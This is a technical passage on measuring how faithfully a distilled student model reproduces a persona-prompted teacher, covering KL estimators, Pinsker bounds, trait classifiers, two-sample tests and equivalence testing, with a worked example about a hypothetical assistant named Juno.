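Forward KL is therefore more sensitive to missing behavior and reverse KL to unwanted extra behavior, so evaluating a persona requires both. Researchers call forward KL mode-covering because a student trained on it must give some probability to everything the teacher might write. They call reverse KL mode-seeking because a student trained on it can concentrate on a few of the teacher's likely choices.

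Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* how much the KL direction used in training affects the student. They trained a separate set of added weights for each of four personas (warm, impersonal, concise and thorough). The teacher was the same base model, given a description of the persona and written feedback on the student's reply, while the student had neither. They trained one version with forward KL and another with reverse KL.

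For the concise persona, the most probable token matched the teacher's at 73% of positions in both versions, but the full distributions were very different. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, was 0.32 for the teacher, 0.93 for the forward version and 0.31 for the reverse version. The reverse version was closer to the teacher in entropy, but it kept only 45% of the probability that the teacher gave to hedging words, compared with 57% for the forward version. An LLM judge preferred the forward version in 55% of all comparisons, in 68% of those where the user wanted an impersonal answer, and in 40% of those where the user wanted a concise one. Shen and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of these differences may come from chance in training.

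Top-token agreement would not have shown any of this. The results also suggest caution about scoring a student with the same divergence used to train it, since training will have focused most on the gaps that this divergence weights most heavily.

### Whose replies to score, and how to add up the positions

The direction of the divergence and the source of the replies are separate choices, though people often pair them by habit. There is a mathematical reason for the habit. As Piskorz and colleagues explain, the forward KL between the models' distributions over whole replies equals the expected sum of token-level forward KLs along replies that the teacher writes. Reverse KL has the same property along replies that the student writes. For a persona prompt $C$, a message $x$ and a reply $y$, the forward version is

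$$D_{KL}\big(\pi_T(y \mid C, x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}\left[\sum_t D_{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid C, x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

An evaluator can measure forward KL on the student's replies, or reverse KL on the teacher's, but summing either over tokens does not give a divergence between the two models' distributions over whole replies.

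Papers differ in the direction of KL they use and in which model writes the replies. Ye and colleagues train with reverse KL on student-written replies. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025), whose student reads one trained token in place of the prompt, uses forward KL on teacher-written replies. A value of 0.05 nats from one set-up therefore isn't comparable to 0.05 nats from the other.

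Teacher-written and student-written replies also expose different faults. On a teacher-written reply that begins "I'm Juno", Student B diverges sharply at the name but may predict the rest quite well once the name is in its context. On its own replies, B writes "I'm an AI assistant", and the comparison then covers what each model would write after that mistake. Student-written replies are more useful for judging how the student will behave in use, since those are what users read, but they can leave out things that only the teacher does.

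Piskorz and colleagues also report that students trained on reasoning tasks picked up less of the teacher's incidental style when training combined reverse KL with student-written replies. This may be welcome when teaching arithmetic, but it matters for personas because style is much of what the student is supposed to learn.

The same fault can look large in the KL divergence summed over a reply and small in the mean per token. Student B's missing name adds 5.9 nats to the sum, whatever the length of the reply. This raises the mean by 0.49 nats in a 12-token reply, but by only 0.03 in a 200-token reply. However, the sum grows with length even when the disagreement at each token is tiny. Reporting the mean, the sum and the typical reply length avoids the confusion.

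### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can sum over all possible replies, so every reported KL between language models is an estimate. The simplest method uses only the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear in the sampled replies. For $M$ replies from the teacher, this Monte Carlo estimate is

$$\hat D_{MC} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_t \ln\frac{\pi_T(y^{(m)}_t \mid C, x, y^{(m)}_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y^{(m)}_t \mid x, y^{(m)}_{<t})}$$

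Bhargava and colleagues estimate their training loss from sampled replies of the prompted model, and *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) describes the sampled-token method as the most common one in on-policy distillation. This method is correct on average but noisy. At Juno's name token, the sample is "Juno" nine times in ten, contributing +6.80 nats, and otherwise the generic word, contributing −2.30. The expected value is the correct one, 5.89 nats, but a small set of samples can produce a negative estimate, even though KL divergence is never negative.

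Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, propose replacing the sampled term at each position with the exact divergence there:

$$\hat D_{RB} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_t D_{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid C, x, y^{(m)}_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^{(m)}_{<t})\big)$$

This is a Rao-Blackwellized estimator, named after the theorem that replacing a random quantity with its conditional average never increases the variance. It returns 5.89 at the name token every time. The estimate still varies with which replies the evaluator sampled, but not with the choice of token at each position, and it is never negative.

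Amini and colleagues compared the Rao-Blackwellized estimator with standard Monte Carlo by measuring the KL divergence between a small model, GPT-2, fine-tuned for positive film reviews and the original. They used 512 prompts and 4,000 replies to each. Both estimators gave a KL of 6.76 nats. With one reply per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for Monte Carlo and 0.11 for the Rao-Blackwellized version, so Monte Carlo would need about twice as many replies to be equally precise. A popular alternative, which adds a correction term to keep every sample positive, did much worse, giving 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Its correction term becomes enormous for replies that the fine-tuned model rarely produces but to which the original assigns a far higher probability.

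The exact method needs little extra computation, because a model already calculates probabilities for its whole vocabulary to generate each token. *KL for a KL* (2026) describes substantial overhead for the full-vocabulary method, with about 150,000 tokens for the Qwen3 models, but that overhead comes from updating the student's weights, which an evaluator doesn't do.

Storage can still be a problem, so many people keep only the $k$ most probable tokens at each position. The measured KL then depends on how they treat the rest. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that lumping all the other tokens into one category gives a value no higher than the true KL. The shortfall is usually small. Some implementations instead keep the student's top $k$ tokens, discard the rest, and rescale both distributions to sum to 1. Suppose "Juno" isn't among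 Student B's top 20 tokens, and the two models divide their remaining probability in the same way among the generic words. After rescaling, the distributions are identical and the measured KL is zero, although the teacher gives 90% of its probability to the discarded name. Lumping the rest into one category would have preserved nearly the whole gap. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) computes the contribution of the top $k$ tokens exactly and estimates the remainder from one sampled token, which gives the right value on average.

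### Why a fixed prompt leaves no irreducible gap

A student can't copy behavior that depends on information it never gets. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, studied this in reasoning tasks, where the teacher reads a reference solution to each problem and the student reads only the problem. They prove that the training loss splits into two parts:

$$L = L^* + I(Y_t; R \mid X, Y_{<t})$$

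$L^*$ measures how far the student is from the best it could do without the solution. The second term is the mutual information between the teacher's next token $Y_t$ and the hidden solution $R$, given the problem $X$ and the earlier tokens. It measures how much knowing the solution would help predict the token, and training can't reduce it. In the experiments, the divergence dipped in the first few steps and then stopped falling, and the trained student began to refer to a "reference solution" that it had not been given.

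*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches the same formula and describes the best possible student under forward KL, whose probabilities average the teacher's over all the hidden contexts that might apply. Suppose an operator's prompt names the assistant Juno for half its users and Vesta for the rest, and nothing in the conversation shows which name applies. The best student gives each name a probability of 0.5. If the teacher is always certain of the name, the forward KL at the name token can't fall below ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

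With one fixed persona prompt, $R$ never varies, so the mutual information is zero. By the theorem, a prompt-free student of Juno could therefore in principle reach a KL of zero, though Yang, Qin and colleagues do not discuss this case. This result concerns only information, so training may still fall short, as it did with Stanton and colleagues' classifiers. But a developer can't blame Juno's remaining divergence on the student's lack of a prompt.

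Many real system prompts also contain today's date, the user's name or retrieved documents, and the irreducible gap returns for any behavior that depends on them. The evaluator can avoid this gap by giving both models the variable parts and removing only the persona from the student's prompt.

### Finding the tokens that the prompt affects

A persona prompt probably has little effect on most tokens of most replies. Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE-OPD*, looked for the tokens it does affect. They trained Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model, to call itself EdgeRunner AI without a prompt. The teacher was the same model, prompted with a paragraph that gave its name, maker and purpose.

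They tested the name by asking 12 questions such as "Who are you?", sampling five replies to each, and searching the replies for phrases in which the model named itself. They also tried 12 ordinary requests, such as a question about the capital of France, to see whether the identity appeared when nobody had asked about it.

Ordinary on-policy training failed, and the student named itself EdgeRunner AI in 0% of replies at every checkpoint. The student wrote its training replies without the paragraph and had practically no chance of producing the name on its own, so the teacher, which scored the tokens in those replies, never had an occurrence of the name to reward. Lazaridis and colleagues then used guided rollouts, in which the student wrote half of its training replies with the paragraph in view but still had to learn those replies without it. Guided training on every token gave the best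 result, 66.7%. The full EDGE-OPD method, which trains on selected tokens and restrains drift from the original model, reached 52% to 56%. The improvement over 0% is much clearer than the ranking among the guided methods, which means little with so few questions and with each method's best checkpoint reported.

To select tokens, EDGE-OPD uses a per-token evidence ratio:

$$e_t = \ln \pi_T(y_t \mid x, C, y_{<t}) - \ln \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

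The same model produces both terms, one with the paragraph $C$ and the other without it. A positive $e_t$ means the paragraph made the token more probable. If the probability of a name rises from 0.001 to 0.9, $e_t$ is 6.8. Lazaridis and colleagues trained separate students on different groups of tokens to find out which tokens contained the identity.

| Tokens used in training | Names itself EdgeRunner AI | Gives its old or a generic identity |
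|---|---|---|
| Positive evidence | 50.0% | 10.4% |
| Negative evidence | 0% | 58.3% |
| Evidence near zero (at most 0.1 either way) | 0% | 70.8% |

Each of the three groups contained more than half of the tokens in its own training run, so the last two didn't fail for lack of training text. Only the tokens that the prompt had made more probable taught the student the name.

This result is about training, so any lesson for measurement is an inference, but an evaluator who scores only the student's own words can probably have the same blind spot. If the student writes "I'm an AI assistant", the log ratio for those words shows that the teacher gave them low probability, but not that it would have written a particular name. The student's replies also leave out what the teacher would say next about its maker and purpose. Teacher-written replies include the name and these details, so at least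 some of the held-out comparison should use them.

An evaluator could also use the evidence ratio to choose which tokens to examine. The ratio doesn't depend on the student, so the evaluator can compute it once on a set of teacher replies and then compare each student's KL on the high-evidence tokens with its KL on the rest. The cutoff would have to be well above zero, because about 65% of tokens in the EDGE-OPD identity run had positive evidence, far more than could have been part of a name.

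This would work well for Student B and badly for Student C. Neither Juno's unprompted base nor the teacher jokes with distressed users, so the persona prompt barely changes the probabilities in those replies and the evidence there is close to zero. An evaluator who kept only the high-evidence tokens would discard the replies in which C does the most harm. The ratio finds what the prompt changed, but a faithful student must also preserve the base model's behavior where the prompt didn't change it.

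### What an average hides

Suppose Juno's developer measures forward KL on held-out prompts, mixed in the same proportions as real traffic. The figures below are invented and are given in nats per token. Each reply counts equally, and B's 0.50 corresponds to a missing name in a 12-token reply.

| Student | Ordinary requests (95%) | Identity questions (4%) | Distressed users (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
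| A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.018 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 |

Student C's average is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.018. Student D's average is nearly three times as high, but C's fault is much more serious. A developer who picked the student with the lowest average would rightly choose A, but would choose C if A weren't available.

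The averages also depend on whether each reply or each token counts equally. If ordinary replies have 200 tokens and identity replies have 12, pooling all the tokens reduces B's average from 0.030 to 0.011, almost the same as A's. Pooling gives short replies very little weight, and a persona's name often appears in a short reply.

Real divergences can be just as uneven within a reply. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, using a symmetric variant of KL. Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of token positions under one training method and more than 98% under another. Persona training may change more positions, since humor can affect many word choices, but the persona's name and the decision to start a joke will still occupy few positions.

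The tokens that diverge most can also change during distillation. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) distilled a model that answers questions about charts, and the mean reverse KL fell from 0.47 to 0.23 nats per token. In the example shown, the start of the answer had a large divergence before training and almost none afterward. The largest remaining disagreement was over a choice of wording. The mean only halved, even though the most important disagreement had gone. With a persona, the wording could just as easily improve while the one token that matters stays wrong.

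Some researchers report the share of positions above a threshold as well as the mean. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts positions with a forward KL above 0.05. This would help separate a student that differs slightly everywhere from one that differs greatly in a few places, but it would still miss a single wrong name in a long reply. Juno's developer would learn more from the largest divergence in each reply and a separate average for each of the three kinds of message. Reading the 50 replies with the highest values would probably expose both B and C within minutes, if the prompt set contains messages that trigger their faults.

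### What Pinsker's inequality guarantees

It would be convenient to turn a small KL into a promise about behavior. Total variation supplies the link, because if the total variation distance between two models' replies is 0.05, then no property of a reply, whether it's a joke, a name or an insult, can be more than five percentage points more common under one model than under the other. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation by KL:

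$$TV \le \sqrt{\frac{D_{KL}}{2}}$$

(*Generalised Pinsker Inequalities* (2009) writes it as $D_{KL} \ge V^2/2$, where $V$ is twice the total variation used here.)

The bound is useful for a single token. A KL of 0.02 nats gives a total variation of at most √0.01 = 0.1, so the probability of any set of next tokens differs by at most 10 percentage points. But users read whole replies. If every reply has 200 tokens and the mean KL is 0.02 nats per token, the KL between whole replies is 200 × 0.02 = 4 nats. The bound is then √2, or about 1.41, which is uninformative because total variation can never exceed 1.

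At 0.02 nats per token, Pinsker's inequality is already empty after 100 tokens, where the sum reaches 2 nats. Even Student A, at 0.01, reaches that point at 200. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality is tighter for large divergences:

$$TV \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-D_{KL}}}$$

According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), the Bretagnolle–Huber bound on total variation distance becomes tighter than Pinsker's when the KL divergence exceeds about 1.594 nats. At 4 nats, the bound is 0.991 out of a maximum of 1, so the two models could still behave in almost completely different ways.

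Running the calculation backward shows that to guarantee Juno's joke rate is within five points of the teacher's, the KL over the whole reply must be at most 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats. For a 200-token reply, that is 0.000025 nats per token, 1/400 of the invented figure for the faithful Student A.

A student may still behave like the teacher when the KL divergence is too large to give a useful bound. For example, it can accumulate 4 nats by preferring "big" to "large" and placing commas differently, while joking as often as the teacher. A developer who wants to know the joke rate should therefore count jokes directly. KL is better suited to finding replies to examine closely and to comparing students on the same prompts with the same settings.

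### KL, total variation and changed decisions

Although the guaranteed bounds are loose, KL might still predict changes in practice. Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.981 between KL and flips on MMLU for compressed models. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) examined the relation in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models, on five collections of text. Felicio measured the share of positions at which the model's most probable token changed, whether or not the change affected the correctness of an answer.

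Total variation, averaged over tokens, was close to the share of top tokens that changed. The ratio of that share to average total variation had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore meant that about 4% of top tokens had changed.

The square root of KL predicted how many tokens changed, but the conversion factor varied fourfold across models and texts. The relationship involves a square root because a small disturbance shifts the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to the disturbance's size, while KL grows with the square of that size. Most of the variation in the factor comes from averaging KL before taking the root. Suppose one text has a KL of 1 nat at one position in 100 and zero elsewhere, while another has 0.01 nats at every position. Both average 0.01 nats, but the mean of the square roots is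 0.01 in the first text and 0.1 in the second, which suggests about ten times as many changed tokens in the second. Among Felicio's texts, divergence was concentrated in a few tokens in school mathematics problems and spread more evenly in ordinary prose.

KL works well for ranking compressed versions of one model on one text. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose rates of change differed by at least 10%. Within the same model and text, the copy with the smaller KL had changed more in only 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and texts, this rose to 10.8% for KL, compared with 1.3% for total variation. For the four students, it would be sensible to compare KL values only on identical prompts and to report total variation too, which takes almost no extra computation once the probabilities are available.

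The ratio near one may not hold for personas. Felicio lists fine-tuning and distillation as untested. The proposed explanation is that compression disturbs a model's outputs much like random noise, with no preferred direction. Persona training shifts outputs in an intended direction by raising the probability of jokes and of one particular name.

The relation doesn't always hold. Suppose that, at a point where a joke could begin, the teacher gives the joke a probability of 0.6 and Student D gives it 0.9. The joke is the more probable choice for both models, so the top token is the same, but total variation is 0.3, and under ordinary sampling users of D get 50% more jokes. Conversely, a shift from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the top token with a total variation of only 0.02.

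One of Felicio's results does apply to any pair of models, because it is proved without assumptions about how they came to differ. If the teacher and student have different top tokens at some position, the total variation between them there is at least half the gap between the teacher's two highest probabilities. At Juno's name token the gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so total variation must be at least 0.4 if the student's top choice is anything other than the name. If a developer measures less than 0.4 there on every name question, the name is still the student's first choice.

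The number of changed tokens also doesn't measure how much the changes matter. Felicio compared two methods of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B. Both produced a KL of 0.10 nats on mathematics problems and changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

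## Trait classifiers and statistical tests on whole responses

To find out how often a student jokes, a developer has to count the jokes in the student's own replies. A trait classifier does this by labeling each finished reply as showing a trait or not. It needs only the two models' text, not their probabilities, but it measures only the traits that the evaluator thought to name. Statistical tests that compare whole samples of replies can detect differences that nobody named, although they give less information about what those differences are.

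### From a word search to a trained classifier

The simplest trait classifier is a fixed rule. To check whether Juno gives its name, a developer can search each reply for "Juno", much as Lazaridis and colleagues searched for phrases in which their student named itself. Such a rule takes almost no compute and anyone can inspect it, but it makes mistakes, such as counting "I'm not Juno, I'm an AI assistant" as a success. Reading a few dozen matches will reveal most of these errors.

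A developer can't detect dry humor by matching words against a list, so they need a model trained on examples. The usual choice is an encoder, a small language model that reads a whole text at once and outputs a probability for each label instead of writing a reply. Building the classifier takes four steps.

1. Collect replies from both the teacher and the student, covering every kind of message in the evaluation.
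2. Label the replies. People can mark which ones contain a joke. A cheaper method takes the label from the prompt, so that every reply written under a humorous prompt counts as humorous.
3. Fine-tune the encoder on most of the labeled replies.
4. Use the rest to choose a threshold, which is the probability above which a reply counts as a joke, and to measure how often the classifier is wrong.

Labeling every teacher reply as humorous would work badly for Juno. The teacher jokes in 60% of its replies to ordinary requests, so 40% of the examples labeled humorous would contain no joke. The encoder would learn to recognize Juno's writing in general rather than humor specifically.

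Classifier errors also distort the measured rates. Suppose the classifier detects 90% of replies with jokes and wrongly flags 5% of plain ones. If the true joke rate is $p$, the measured rate is

$$0.90p + 0.05(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.85p$$

The teacher's measured rate is then 56% instead of 60%, and Student D's is 81.5% instead of 90%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 25.5. The teacher never jokes with distressed users, but its measured rate with them is 5%.

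This calculation assumes that the classifier has the same error rates on both models' replies. If it was trained on the teacher's jokes and the student's jokes take a different form, it may miss more of the student's. The developer should therefore measure the classifier's error rates separately for each model.

### Overall rates, separate rates and paired agreement

The quickest comparison is to subtract one model's overall trait rate from the other's, but this hides Student C's fault because C jokes in 60.0% of its replies overall and the teacher in 59.4%. A developer would need about 105,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. If C joked in 59.4% of replies to everyone, this comparison couldn't reveal the fault with any number of replies, because the overall rates would be equal.

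An evaluator who measures separate rates for each kind of message can tell C from the teacher after only a few messages. Given ten messages from distressed users, the teacher jokes in none of its replies and C jokes in about six. The chance that C jokes in none of the ten is 0.4 to the power of 10, or about 1 in 10,000. The evaluator only has to include enough of these rare messages, since a random sample of Juno's traffic would contain too few.

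Another option is paired agreement, the share of messages on which both models' replies get the same label. It works well for behavior that hardly varies. For example, Student A gives its name whenever the teacher does, so the two agree on 100% of identity questions, while Student B and the teacher agree on none.

When behavior varies from one sample to the next, paired agreement can give a less faithful student a higher score. Suppose the teacher has a 60% chance of joking on every ordinary request. Two of its replies to the same request then agree with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and Student A, which also jokes 60% of the time, scores the same 52%. Student D jokes 90% of the time and scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, which is higher than the teacher's agreement with its own replies. A student that always joked would score 60%. Comparing joke rates message by message, with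 several replies to each message from each model, avoids this problem.

### Saturation and exaggeration

A yes-or-no label cannot record how strongly a reply shows a trait. A joke classifier detects the difference between student D and the teacher only because D jokes in more replies. If D joked in the same 60% of replies as the teacher but made three jokes in each instead of one, the classifier would measure the same rate for both.

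The problem is worse for a persona that shows in every reply. If a teacher is sarcastic 100% of the time, any student that is at least as sarcastic also scores 100%, so the score can't show whether the student is more sarcastic. The evaluator then needs a count, such as jokes per reply, or a graded rating of intensity. The classifier's probability is a poor substitute because it measures confidence that the trait is present, and one obvious joke can bring it close to 1.

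### Open Character Training

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya and colleagues used a trait classifier to test 11 distilled personas: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, "flourishing" (which puts the good of humanity first) and "misaligned" (which hides harm in advice that looks helpful). The prompted teacher was GLM 4.5 Air, an open model. The students were smaller models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

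The second and final stage trained the student on 10,000 reflections and 2,000 conversations it had written itself. Maiya and colleagues tested the students after distillation alone and again after this stage.

They fine-tuned an encoder called ModernBERT as a classifier to predict which of the 11 personas a reply fits best. The training data contained replies to 500 prompts in every persona, with each persona produced in four ways: a system prompt, activation steering (adjusting the model's internal activations as it runs), distillation alone, and the full method. This gave 22,000 replies for each of the three base models. They trained a separate classifier for each base model because the same trait looked different across models.

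They then tried to make the models drop the role by generating all the replies again with one of eight instructions added to the prompt, such as an order to answer neutrally and without any particular style. The score was F1, which combines the share of a persona's replies that the classifier finds with the share of replies assigned to that persona that really belong to it. A perfect score is 1. Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering was much more robust for Llama and Gemma but did poorly for Qwen. The full method had the highest average F1.

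In a second test, the original model wrote an ordinary, out-of-character answer to the user's first message. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the student wrote the next reply. The F1 scores for that reply, averaged over the personas, were as follows.

| Student | Distillation alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

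Students trained with distillation alone more often continued in the generic style of the first answer. Single-question tests would not have revealed this weakness.

The classifier had no label for a reply with no persona, so it had to assign even a completely generic reply to one of the 11 personas. If it labeled all such replies nonchalant, a nonchalant student that had lost its persona would appear to have kept it. Averaging over the personas reduces this error, but a single persona's score could be very misleading.

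Second, the classifier was trained only on replies to ordinary prompts, and the test replies were unlike those in its training data. A low score could mean that the student dropped the persona, or that it kept a muted version that the classifier did not detect. People would have to label a sample of the test replies to find out which.

None of these comparisons includes the actual teacher, which is their most important limitation as evidence of fidelity. The "prompting" baseline is the student's own base model with a persona prompt, so Llama students are compared with prompted Llama, not prompted GLM. The results are good evidence that training makes a persona harder to dislodge than a prompt does in the same model, but they do not show that the students behave like GLM. If GLM drops the role when a user asks it to, a faithful student should too, and a high F1 would be a sign of infidelity.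 Running prompted GLM through the same conversations would turn these comparisons into fidelity tests.

Maiya and colleagues also measured which traits each model tends to choose. They gave a model two single-word traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. The model answered a real user's message, and an LLM judge decided which trait the answer showed. They calculated an Elo score for each trait from 25,000 answers, using the chess rating system in which a win against a highly rated opponent earns more points.

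Before training, the trait rankings of the three base models had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving persona, the average was 0.87, so three quite different models had converged on a similar character. Again, nobody measured GLM's ranking. Its correlation with a student's ranking would be a useful fidelity score because the rankings cover many traits that the persona's author never mentioned. Measuring GLM's ranking would require a different judge, since the judge here was GLM 4.5 Air itself. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as classifiers may introduce bias and circularity.

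The same judge compared pairs of replies and chose the more coherent one, given the persona. Verdicts were kept only if they stayed the same when the two replies were swapped, to reduce the effect of order. The table gives the full method's win rate.

| Full method compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with a persona prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
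| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Distillation alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

These results capture some of what a persona label misses. In one example, a steered Llama answered a question about vaccines in capitals, with dozens of words strung together by hyphens. The reply was certainly sarcastic but almost unreadable. Prompted Gemma did better than the other prompted models, and its 43.5% against the full method is close to a tie given a standard error of 6.2 points. Maiya and colleagues attribute Gemma's better result to its less exaggerated acting.

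### Training a classifier to tell the models apart

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose traits in advance can label each reply with the model that wrote it and train a classifier to predict the label. If it does no better than 50% on replies to new messages, it has found no difference. Higher accuracy $a$ sets a minimum for the total variation distance between the models, apart from sampling error:

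$$TV \ge 2a - 1$$

An accuracy of 65% therefore means a distance of at least 0.30. The replies the classifier identifies most confidently are a good place to start reading.

The mix of messages matters as much here as it does for trait rates. Over Juno's normal traffic, even the best possible classifier could identify Student C's replies with at most 50.5% accuracy, because C's replies differ only for the 1% of users who are distressed. On those users' messages alone, it could reach at least 80%.

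High accuracy can also come from a trivial difference. If the student always leaves out a final line break, a classifier may separate the models almost perfectly even though no user would notice the omission. Cleaning up the formatting before training the classifier reduces this risk.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) reject trained classifiers for checking commercial services because the classifiers need too many queries. The number of queries is less of a concern for a developer who runs both models.

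### The kernel two-sample test

*Model Equality Testing*, by Gao and colleagues, compares two samples of replies without training anything. The user chooses a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two replies are. For each message, the test computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(t,t')] + \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(t,s)]$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are two teacher replies to the message, and $s$ and $s'$ are two student replies. If the models behave alike, a teacher reply resembles a student reply as much as it resembles another teacher reply, and the MMD is zero. The result is then averaged over messages.

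For example, let the kernel $k$ be 1 if both replies contain a joke and 0 otherwise. If the teacher jokes with probability $p$ and the student with probability $q$, the formula gives $p^2 + q^2 - 2pq = (p-q)^2$. This is 0.3² = 0.09 for Student D on an ordinary request and 0.6² = 0.36 for Student C with a distressed user. Because the differences are squared before averaging, extra jokes on some prompts can't cancel missing jokes on others. But C's average over all traffic is only 0.0036, because distressed users are rare.

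Gao and colleagues mostly used the Hamming kernel, which needs no label and counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. The evaluator can use a permutation test to decide whether the resulting MMD is larger than chance would produce.

1. Compute the MMD between the teacher's replies and the student's.
2. Mix all the replies together and split them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
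3. Compute the MMD between the two random groups.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times.

The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as that of the real split. If the two models were identical, the labels for which model produced each reply would be arbitrary, and shuffling them would not systematically change the MMD. A p-value below 0.05 therefore counts as evidence that the models differ.

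Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, limited to 50 tokens per reply, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. (Watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern to a model's text.) Power varied greatly between models. The test always detected 8-bit compression of Llama-3 70B but detected it in Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate of about 5%.

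In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 produced different distributions from the models Meta had released.

The test also detected 42 steps of fine-tuning more than half the time. This makes its result less useful for distillation, because every student has been fine-tuned. With enough replies, the test would reject even Student A, whose remaining differences from the teacher might not matter.

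The size of the MMD is more informative than the test's pass-or-fail result. Gao and colleagues found that one company's version of Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from the original, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. For Juno, the natural comparison is the distance between the teacher and the unprompted base.

Gao and colleagues point out that the Hamming kernel compares how often each token appears at each position but ignores which tokens appear together. Suppose the teacher answers a message with "Sorry" and a plain sentence half the time, and with "Sure" and a joke the other half. If the student instead pairs "Sorry" with the joke and "Sure" with the plain sentence, also half the time each, the Hamming distance is zero, although the two models never write the same reply. Other kernels can detect any difference in principle, but they usually need many more replies.

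### Later tests

The Hamming test performed less well in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), where its power against compressed versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. Differences in the software running the model also produced false results.

Zhu and colleagues designed a test that needs only one reply per message from the model being tested. For Juno, the student would write one reply to each message and the teacher would write 100. The test scores each reply by how high its tokens rank among the teacher's predictions, then records where the student's score falls among the teacher's 100. If the models are the same, every position from lowest to highest is equally likely. If the student's scores cluster around any position over many messages, that is evidence that the models differ.

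They tested this on real users' messages, limiting replies to 30 tokens and mixing altered and original models in different proportions. When the alteration was a hidden system prompt that encouraged harmful answers, the test's power averaged 86% to 90% across the proportions. This suggests that the test can also detect the effect of a persona prompt, at least one that changes the first 30 tokens of a reply. Against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, average power was only about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate.

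One of their comparisons shows how formatting can distort the Hamming kernel's results. A service running Mistral omitted the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position. The Hamming test flagged the service in every trial, but in only 21% of trials once the space was restored.

*API-TAIL* (2026) also uses one reply per message, but scores it directly under the claimed model, which avoids generating 100 replies for comparison. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) fixes the random seed used for sampling, so a second run of the same model reproduces more than 98% of the tokens. With this method, 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly. It checks that a company is running exactly the right model and running it correctly, which is too strict a test for a retrained student.

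### Why finding no difference is not enough

All of these tests assume that the two models are the same and check for evidence against that. If a test finds no difference, the models may be alike, or the sample may be too small to show one. Zhu and colleagues say that their tests "correctly confirm behavioral equivalence" for models running on two kinds of graphics processor. The conclusion is probably right because the weights were the same, but the tests did not establish it. The same tests also found no difference for most of the 8-bit models, even though those models were different.

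To show equivalence, an evaluator has to start from the opposite assumption, that the difference is too large to accept, and collect enough evidence to reject it. The standard method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. Let $\Delta$ be the student's trait rate minus the teacher's, and let $m$ be the equivalence margin. The two hypotheses to reject are

$$H_{01}: \Delta \le -m \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_{02}: \Delta \ge m$$

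Rejecting the first null hypothesis shows that the student's rate isn't too low, and rejecting the second shows that it isn't too high. The evaluator tests each at the 5% level and declares equivalence only if both are rejected. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) explains that the larger of the two p-values is the p-value of the whole procedure. This is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval for $\Delta$ lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

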